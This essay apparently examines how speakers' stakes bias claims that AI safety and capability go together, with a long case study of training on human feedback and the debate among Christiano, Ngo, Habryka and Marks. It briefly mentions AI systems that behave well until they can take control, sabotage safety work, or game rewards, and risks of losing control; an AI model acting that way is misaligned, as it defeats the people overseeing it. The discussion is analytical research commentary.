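Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that listeners can end up worse off when speakers declare their stakes, even though this lets listeners make allowances. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe the experiment. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Better-informed advisers suggested a value, but some earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't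 know about the conflict. A second experiment, with house prices in Pittsburgh, had much the same result.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations. The first was that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Some did, but a smaller group became more restrained. They found stronger evidence for the second, "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. Participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

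Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, participants chose between two dice games, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of participants complied if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% complied if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when they could choose in private or had time to think.

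A newspaper reader can reject Dario Amodei's argument without having to face him afterwards. Rejecting it is more likely to be awkward for a journalist who depends on an AI company for interviews, or for a young researcher whose mentor owns shares in one.

Other researchers have found in experiments that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. For instance, some advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie, and feedback often exposed it. They argue that real advisers are more often sincere but biased. They declared no conflict of interest, but Cain had a stake because he was defending his own experiments. Readers can still check his argument by looking up what the advisers in each experiment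 were told.

If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure will help least with vague claims such as "safety and capability go together", which a speaker can always defend as a sincere opinion. It should help more with claims such as "this safeguard adds 1% to our computing bill", where an exaggeration could later embarrass the speaker. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested advisers who had reputations to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure could make matters worse, and that competition for clients might make it unnecessary.

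In theory, discounting claims because of the speaker's motives could also reduce what the speaker discloses. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, analyses a seller who reveals information about products partly to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. If buyers know which products are profitable, the seller can no longer steer them and may reveal less, which can leave buyers worse off. An AI company might similarly publish fewer safety reports if everyone dismissed them as advertising.

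None of this justifies speakers concealing their stakes. Loewenstein and colleagues found that listeners did discount conflicted advice when they also received unconflicted advice, knew which was which, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A reader can create most of these conditions by reading a disinterested account of the same question before the company's. Writing down an estimate first also helps, because people tend to stay close to the first figure they hear even if they know it is unreliable.

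### Discounting both sides

A speaker's bias doesn't prove the speaker wrong, though some people treat it as if it did. In the calculation above, the executive's endorsement raised the listener's estimate from 30% to 34%. Discounting the endorsement completely would have left the estimate at 30%. Lowering it further would make sense only if executives praised safety more often when it didn't pay than when it did.

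The opposite mistake is to ignore the speaker and judge the arguments purely on their merits. Gregory Lewis, whose essay on the opera lover introduced the suspicion of convenient beliefs, imagines a Christian apologist explaining why the evidence favours God's existence. Each of her arguments may be reasonable, but she has probably chosen the ones that favour her side, so her listener should make some allowance for those she left out. Lewis accepts that a busy person may sometimes ignore partisans and look for impartial sources, but he warns that people who do this too eagerly will only entrench their existing beliefs.

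Accusations of bias also invite counter-accusations. Sacks says Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic's defenders could answer that Sacks, who has spent much of his career investing in technology companies, dislikes rules that might hurt start-ups. Both accusations could be true without settling whether the rules are good.

The same discount applies to a critic with a stake in the answer. Suppose the critic has a 95% chance of denying that safety pays if it doesn't, and an 80% chance if it does. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. Multiplying this by the executive's 1.19 gives 1, which returns the listener to 30%. The listener has learned almost nothing from two interested parties who contradict each other, and needs better evidence.

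Critics filter evidence too, sometimes without noticing. Tech Trenches says every warning Anthropic issued in 2026 came close to a product launch or a fundraising event. It admits it can't prove anyone planned this, but treats the pattern as suspicious. Some of the warnings were 10 or 11 days away from the event they were matched with. If a company has 12 evenly spaced launches or financial events a year, then 12 × 23 = 276 days, or about three-quarters of the year, are within 11 days of one. Most warnings would therefore fall near an event even if the company chose the dates at random.

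Richard Ngo also has a stake in his criticism of alignment research at AI companies. In *What just happened?*, he says he is now excited about agent foundations, the theoretical study of intelligent agents. This alternative looks more valuable if the companies' practical approach has failed. But Ngo also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. This admission weakens his case, so it deserves a smaller discount than his accusations.

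### Telling inside knowledge from interest

People who work at AI companies may believe in convergence because they gain from it, or because they have seen results that outsiders haven't. Dismissing their opinions as purely self-interested would mean ignoring some of the best-informed testimony. Lewis suggests several ways to tell these two reasons apart.

The most practical test is to see how well insiders forecast related matters. If they know more, they should be better than outsiders at anticipating where informed opinion will go. Ngo credits several people who worked on alignment at AI companies with impressive forecasts. In 2019, for instance, Jan Leike argued in a talk at DeepMind that advanced AI might be about six years away, when few of his colleagues agreed. Paul Christiano predicted a more gradual rise in AI's abilities than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI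 risk, did, and Ngo thinks Christiano was right.

But the forecasts must concern the same kind of question as the claim. Ngo complains that people took Christiano's success as evidence for OpenAI's whole strategy, which he thinks was a mistake. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve has shown that they understand capability, but to show that they understand convergence, they would have to predict something like which safety methods will slow a product down.

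Lewis's next test is whether people who reason well tend to move towards a belief as they learn more, which would support it. Famous cases are a poor guide, because a researcher who resigns in protest is more likely to make the news than one who quietly becomes more optimistic. Even a full count can mislead. Suppose 30 of 200 believers in convergence become doubters, while 20 of 100 doubters become believers. More people have moved towards doubt, but a doubter was more likely to change sides (20%) than a believer (15%). It is also hard to identify good reasoners without picking those one agrees with, so a record of accurate forecasts would be a fairer standard.

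The last test compares people who learned the same things in a different order. Some researchers worried about AI safety before they joined a company, while others joined first and learned about the dangers there. If both groups now know the same things, the order shouldn't affect their views. If those who joined first are much more likely to believe in convergence, at least one group is probably biased, although the test can't show which. People choose when to join a company, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

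Another approach is to give inside knowledge to people without a stake in the claim. The nonprofit METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, it found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's conclusion is still more credible than the same statement from an Anthropic employee, because METR saw the evidence and doesn't profit from Anthropic's success.

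### Checking one's own belief

Lewis also proposed a way for people to catch this fault in themselves. Someone who adopts an important new belief should expect it to change some of their other opinions and plans. Suppose an engineer who builds coding assistants becomes convinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, then concludes that building coding assistants is the best way to prevent one. The conclusion could be correct, but it is suspicious that such an important new belief has not changed the engineer's plans.

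It helps to notice where the argument stopped. The engineer might stop after pointing out that coding assistants reveal alignment failures and dismissing more direct safety work as too speculative. The idea that coding assistants will help prevent a catastrophe is speculative too, so the engineer needs to compare the two and ask why this product would help more than the many others that also reveal failures.

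Ngo describes another warning sign in "overhang" arguments. He heard one from Sam Altman, who argued that faster progress now prevents a sudden jump later. These arguments depend on something else holding progress back, such as a shortage of computer chips. Ngo says people tended to defend speeding up the part they wanted to work on while assuming another part was the constraint. If researchers make this argument about algorithms, investment and chips, nothing remains to slow progress down. Anyone who relies on such an argument should write down the constraint and check later whether it has held.

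People should also decide in advance what would change their minds. Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believes AI can be built safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong. Without an agreed sign of failure, a company could make the promise sincerely and never act on it.

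A useful commitment specifies an observation, a date and how much the person's belief will change. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that safety work improves products on average. Before anyone has results, they might choose the next safeguard a company adds to its coding assistant as a test. They might predict a 70% chance that the safeguard leaves the assistant at least as useful if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a good result should raise their belief to about 43% and a bad one should lower it to about 18%. Someone who would count a good result as evidence for convergence but blame a bad one on rushed engineering can discover this inconsistency before the result arrives, while it is still easy to correct.

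## A worked case: training on human feedback

Supporters and critics of the convergence claim both cite RLHF, or training on people's ratings. Supporters point out that it made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. Critics such as Richard Ngo reply that safety researchers used it to build the products they were worried about. Both could be right, since RLHF may have improved safety and also sped up capability. Neither effect would settle whether its inventors believed in it for good reasons.

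### From a research plan to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano began writing about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected the basic version to have problems once systems did things that people couldn't evaluate, or behaved well only until they had a chance to take control. RLHF was meant to come first, followed by methods such as debate and iterated amplification that would let people supervise systems stronger than themselves.

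Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He first considered testing the idea with computer-generated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The early experiments involved training simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but later said both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

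One obstacle was that the language models were too weak to learn much from feedback. Amodei has since said that this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". In 2019 he had told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of the period, quotes the 2019 remark and describes how Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, supported it.

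*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to customers' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, GPT-3 was trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who used its models, and in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) it called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

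ChatGPT followed in late 2022. According to Ngo, it inherited techniques from InstructGPT and much of its code from WebGPT, OpenAI's earlier browsing model.

DeepMind had taken a similar route. Irving moved there from OpenAI and in 2020 started work with Jack Rae on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as an improvement in alignment, and Ngo considers it important for the later development of Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalled expecting RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", but he concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

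Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic had to invent the assistant, the predecessor of Claude, before it had anything to align.

### Whether it sped up capability

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 retrospective, soon after ChatGPT came out, arguing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, companies had other quick fixes, and somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He later added a guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or about four days if the figure is 0.3% over four years.

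Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capability as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have. He said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate by half.

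The two men disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's guess was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed unusually directly at AGI. Both guesses cover ChatGPT's whole effect. Habryka attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, whereas Christiano thought a free, convenient chat window had mattered more, along with progress since GPT-3 that the public hadn't noticed.

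Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is a comparison from the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

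Ngo cites the comparison to rebut Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. But he mistakenly adds, in brackets, that the larger model had already received that kind of training, when it was plain GPT-3. The comparison therefore shows that the whole InstructGPT process, including imitation, worked better than no such training.

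A more relevant figure in the paper is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the baseline that had learned only by imitation. This supports a weaker version of Ngo's point, since raters clearly noticed what the later steps added. But it doesn't show that imitation could never have caught up. The imitation model learned from about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model also drew on rankings for about 33,000, so more or better examples might have closed some of the gap.

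Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, raised a different objection. She told Ngo that InstructGPT was probably overfitted, meaning it had learned to please the particular people who judged it. In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo called this plausible but said it didn't change his point much. When a commenter asked why not, he conceded that overfitting could bring the hundredfold difference in size "a long way down".

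Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the raters who had. The test requests also came from customers whose data the model hadn't trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few contractors. However, the new raters came from similar agencies and might have shared a taste for, say, confident or tidy answers, and judging single answers is different from relying on a model for work.

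The comparison is also weak evidence of raw ability. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and said it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. A small model that answers politely still knows much less than a large one. Raters' preferences are better evidence that RLHF made language models easier to sell, which could speed up capability progress by attracting investment.

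Ngo's other example is Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023. He says Microsoft hadn't used RLHF on it, so its behaviour shows how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. But his claim about Sydney's training seems to be based on an outsider's guess. One participant in the earlier debate also thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that OpenAI's models without RLHF did not. Those models are a better comparison for judging RLHF's effect. Christiano thought the difference between OpenAI's last model trained by imitation and its first successor trained with RLHF was real but modest, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

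Even a large commercial effect wouldn't count against safety researchers if companies would have used RLHF just as soon without them. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on it if people had argued forcefully that RLHF would accelerate commercial AI. The only other company Habryka knew of with a similar system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Ngo makes this point about the whole field, saying that people who claimed someone else would build it anyway were often referring to other safety researchers who used the same excuse.

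Hassabis's recollection supports Ngo. If the head of DeepMind expected RLHF to fail, its value wasn't obvious to everyone working on capability, and Irving's team probably led the company to adopt it sooner. It is harder to estimate how much sooner, because Sydney and ChatGPT appeared within months of each other, and once users had shown they wanted a chatbot, many companies had a reason to find out how to make one.

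Sam Marks accepted many of Ngo's examples, even though, as an alignment researcher at Anthropic, he has a professional reason to play down the acceleration. That makes his agreement stronger evidence than the same statement from a critic. But he was responding to Ngo's version of the history, so he isn't an independent witness to each event.

RLHF very probably sped up commercial AI, though the estimates for ChatGPT range only from weeks to a few months. The effect could be larger if RLHF also deserves some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which Amodei scaled up partly to have models worth training on human feedback. Christiano wrote that the strongest case that safety researchers at OpenAI did harm rests on their involvement in training language models, not on RLHF itself.

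### The overhang argument

Christiano's second defence was that speeding up AI early would slow it down later. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate language models for longer and then rush to invest once they realised their mistake. He thought most useful safety work would happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he wanted that stage to last as long as possible. He also preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a cheaper system leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending. Sam Altman made a version of the same argument when he claimed that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a compute overhang.

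Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and AI has to pass through a dangerous stage that is shorter when more chips are available. If AI reaches this stage when there are 100 units of chips, the stage lasts six months. If researchers speed AI up so that it gets there a year earlier, there are only 50 units and the stage lasts twelve months. The researchers lose a year of preparation but gain six months of warning when it is most useful, which could be worthwhile.

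Now suppose the early progress produces a hit product, which persuades investors to buy chips a year sooner. AI then reaches the dangerous stage a year early with 100 units of chips, the stage lasts six months, and the researchers have lost a year with no benefit in return.

Ngo thinks events have gone much more like the second case. *What just happened?* points out that AI investment accounted for 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. This makes it hard to treat the supply of chips as a fixed limit that early progress would run into, though it doesn't prove that RLHF caused the boom.

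Ngo also argues that many safety researchers have undermined the overhang argument themselves. They now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. If that is coming, work that used up the spare computing power sooner also brought the singularity closer. Ngo doesn't expect a software-only singularity, but he argues that people who defended acceleration by appealing to overhangs can't easily reconcile that defence with their current views.

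Marks conceded that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect", and gave the software-only singularity as his reason. He had an incentive to defend as much of Christiano's retrospective as he could, because it is one of the best arguments for the kind of research Marks does.

One commenter still defended the argument, pointing out that even a software-only singularity would run more slowly on fewer chips, so it would be better for it to start before chips accumulate. That point is correct, though limited, and it answers Ngo's claim that the two ideas are incoherent together. Another commenter replied that automated research now seems likely to arrive just as spending on chips is rising most steeply, so the attempts to use up the overhang were timed about as badly as possible.

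The argument therefore isn't a fallacy, but it assumes that early progress won't attract much extra hardware, and ChatGPT made that assumption doubtful. Christiano was writing after ChatGPT's release but before anyone could see how large the boom would be. Altman's later plan for chip factories undercut his own version of the argument, so his use of it deserves more suspicion, even if he believed it at first.

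### Whether it improved safety

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT behaved better than GPT-3 on several measures. When the answer had to come from a text the user supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

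The compared models share the same architecture, so the improvements can't come from InstructGPT being bigger. OpenAI had a stake in the results but published the disappointing ones too. Overall, the results are good evidence that RLHF improved ordinary behaviour, which is the kind of safety customers also want. They don't show that RLHF helps with systems too capable for people to judge, which was the reason for starting the research.

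On that larger question, Christiano argued that RLHF was a necessary first step. He thought few people would work on its deeper flaws before anyone had built it or seen it fail. Debate and similar methods need many of the same components, such as a reward model that learns from scarce human judgements. He also worried that an alignment community that avoided every useful problem would have no practical experience when it needed to apply its ideas.

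Marks gave a scientific reason for the same order of work. Suppose researchers try debate and the AI system's answers improve. The experiment also uses human ratings, which might have produced the whole improvement. Researchers can find out only by comparing debate with plain RLHF. Marks thinks that skipping simple methods like RLHF "almost always backfires", and that Ngo is wrong to criticise Christiano for studying RLHF when Christiano was really interested in something more ambitious.

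Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information. He would rather see researchers investigate debate out of curiosity, the way Darwin studied beetles. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't address the point about baselines, because a curious researcher also needs to know what caused a result.

Marks's argument best supports running experiments. OpenAI had trained language models with human feedback by 2019, and by 2020 it had refined the method enough that it seemed ready for products. A scientist who needed a baseline could have stopped there. Making RLHF the default for paying customers needs further justification, such as Christiano's point about practical experience or the benefit to customers.

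The more ambitious steps have also been slow to follow. *What just happened?* claims that, "to a first approximation", they never came. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising stronger systems, and says neither went very far. Christiano admitted in 2023 that most of the follow-up work hadn't performed well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on much smaller models, and was off by a factor of about a hundred. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. His admission is fairly credible because it concedes a weakness in his own best-known research.

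But Marks doubted that Ngo had shown the research did more harm than good. He summarised the case for changing his own career as two claims: that he makes much the same choices that Christiano and Jan Leike made, and that those choices made things worse. He accepted the first claim without argument and said that if the second were true he should stop. He thought Ngo had listed the harms in detail but assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

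Some of the downsides were also unavoidable, in his view, because fixing alignment faults improves products. He expects this to hold even for research on deeper dangers, since a method that makes a future system trustworthy would probably make today's chatbots more reliable too. Evidence that the research helped a company commercially therefore doesn't show that anyone should have avoided it. He added that AI companies still compete mainly on intelligence, and that very capable models sell well even when poorly aligned.

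Marks also listed ways in which the situation is better than it might have been. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks that can't be graded automatically, such as investigating how another AI system misbehaved. He thinks all of this owes a lot to building AI from language models, an approach safety researchers had argued for.

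These advantages matter more if safety depends on improving AI in stages. Marks hopes that each generation of AI systems will be safe and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. A model that is slightly less likely to sabotage that work, or slightly better at it, would then be valuable even if it was far from perfectly aligned.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He also thinks that "safe" means something different for a system that can't yet seize power than for one that can, and that a company following Marks's plan could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. Marks accepted that separating luck from the effects of safety research was important, but neither offered a way to do it.

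Another commenter objected that Marks seemed to be comparing against a world with today's models and no alignment, where AI systems cause havoc. In practice, a company that couldn't control its models would face lawsuits and regulators, sell less and develop new models more slowly. On this view, alignment research prevented less damage than Marks supposes, because without it companies would have deployed fewer dangerous systems. But some companies might have released them anyway, which would weaken the objection.

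Anyone counting the benefits also has to treat the harms the same way. One of Christiano's critics said in 2023 that if companies would have adopted RLHF regardless, his work could have done no good either. Christiano rightly answered that doing something sooner matters. But if safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they gave themselves an extra year to study its faults and the industry an extra year of better products. Neither defenders nor critics can count one of these effects and dismiss the other because somebody would have done the work anyway.

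Nobody has done this accounting, so the evidence for a net improvement in safety is much weaker than the evidence for better behaviour. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano himself put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. One reason he gave is that companies train AI agents to maximize reward.

### Whether the belief was motivated

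In *What just happened?*, Ngo mainly accuses researchers at all three companies of using safety to justify work they wanted to do for other reasons. He admits that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted an argument. The evidence also varies considerably between people and decisions.

Ngo's case against DeepMind's researchers is one of the weaker ones. Some of them argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error for rewards. Ngo says that people who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, and he takes their pioneering it as significant evidence of insincerity. But RLHF adds a relatively short period of reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned most of what it knows from human writing. Someone could consistently prefer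 that to an agent that learned everything by trial and error in a virtual world.

The justification for WebGPT looks worse. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered telling the people involved that making models more honest by letting them browse was "obviously not a good theory of impact". If that memory is accurate, they went ahead despite a colleague's objection. That is consistent with wanting to do the project anyway, but also with an ordinary disagreement. The memory should be treated with some caution, because the commenter's main conclusion from Ngo's history was that their own view had been right all along.

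Christiano's decision to start work on RLHF is the hardest to explain by his job. He published the idea two years before he joined OpenAI, so his salary and colleagues there can't have led him to it. He left in 2021 to concentrate on theory and founded a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. One commenter argued that this would be surprising if he had chosen his work for prestige. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at an AI company diminish after a few years, so leaving was consistent with his account. That may be true, but neither staying nor leaving is strong evidence for his account if it fits both.

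Another piece of evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Christiano about much of alignment and had no obvious stake in OpenAI's success. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the RLHF research, and a second added that he meant a later paper on summarising text. He particularly liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had then measured when it did. Yudkowsky wasn't endorsing RLHF as a strategy, but Ngo said the praise might move him slightly away from thinking that the work had gone badly in a predictable way, and towards seeing it as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

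The 2023 retrospective is better evidence of bias than the original decision. According to Ngo, its first version didn't mention ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. It also left out the preference results in the InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-authored. Someone who wanted to believe that RLHF had little commercial effect might well overlook exactly these two things. However, Christiano later discussed ChatGPT at length with Habryka and gave estimates of its effect that others could criticise.

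Habryka also remembered Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more capability researchers would already have been working on it. If Habryka's memory is right, Christiano made a prediction that was convenient for him and held up badly. But Habryka warned that he might be misremembering, and the story makes Habryka look good, since he had spent two years arguing the opposite.

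The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has since appointed Christiano to its board, in September 2026. He says he has no shares in OpenAI and had none when he joined NIST, the American government's standards agency, but this doesn't cover the time when he wrote the retrospective. In reply to a question about *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement. According to one reader's summary, the agreement barred former employees from disparaging the company, though Christiano disputes part of the summary's analysis. Either way, his silence about OpenAI's faults after 2021 is poor evidence that he saw none. The main reason to discount his estimate of RLHF's commercial effect is that he helped to invent RLHF.

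Ngo's accusations also warrant some skepticism. He wrote in *What just happened?* that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper, which helped persuade other researchers that larger models would keep improving. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred the claim from Amodei's leading the team and being senior author. He retracted it but still suspected that the source had been too kind to Amodei.

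That error and the mistaken note about InstructGPT both made safety researchers look worse. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, and Ngo corrected one of them in public, but they suggest that he is a less reliable guide to why people made the arguments he heard than to the arguments themselves, which he was well placed to hear because he worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. He has also become more committed to his position, and it would now be awkward for him to decide that Christiano had been right about RLHF. Ngo resigned from Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, when Christiano joined the board, and wrote that working with OpenAI had led both of them to behave in "low-integrity ways".

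Marks has the opposite stake, because a verdict against Christiano would also count against his own career. As an Anthropic employee, he would probably say that the benefits may be large whether or not they were, so his claim is weak evidence until someone measures them. He deserves more credit for admitting that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, since this means he can't dismiss Ngo's history as being about other people's mistakes.

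Motivated reasoning probably influenced some of the decisions that led to ChatGPT. The best evidence concerns the overhang argument and the claim that WebGPT was an alignment project, both of which gave people at OpenAI a reason to continue work that was already rewarding. There is much less evidence that motivated reasoning explains why Christiano proposed RLHF.
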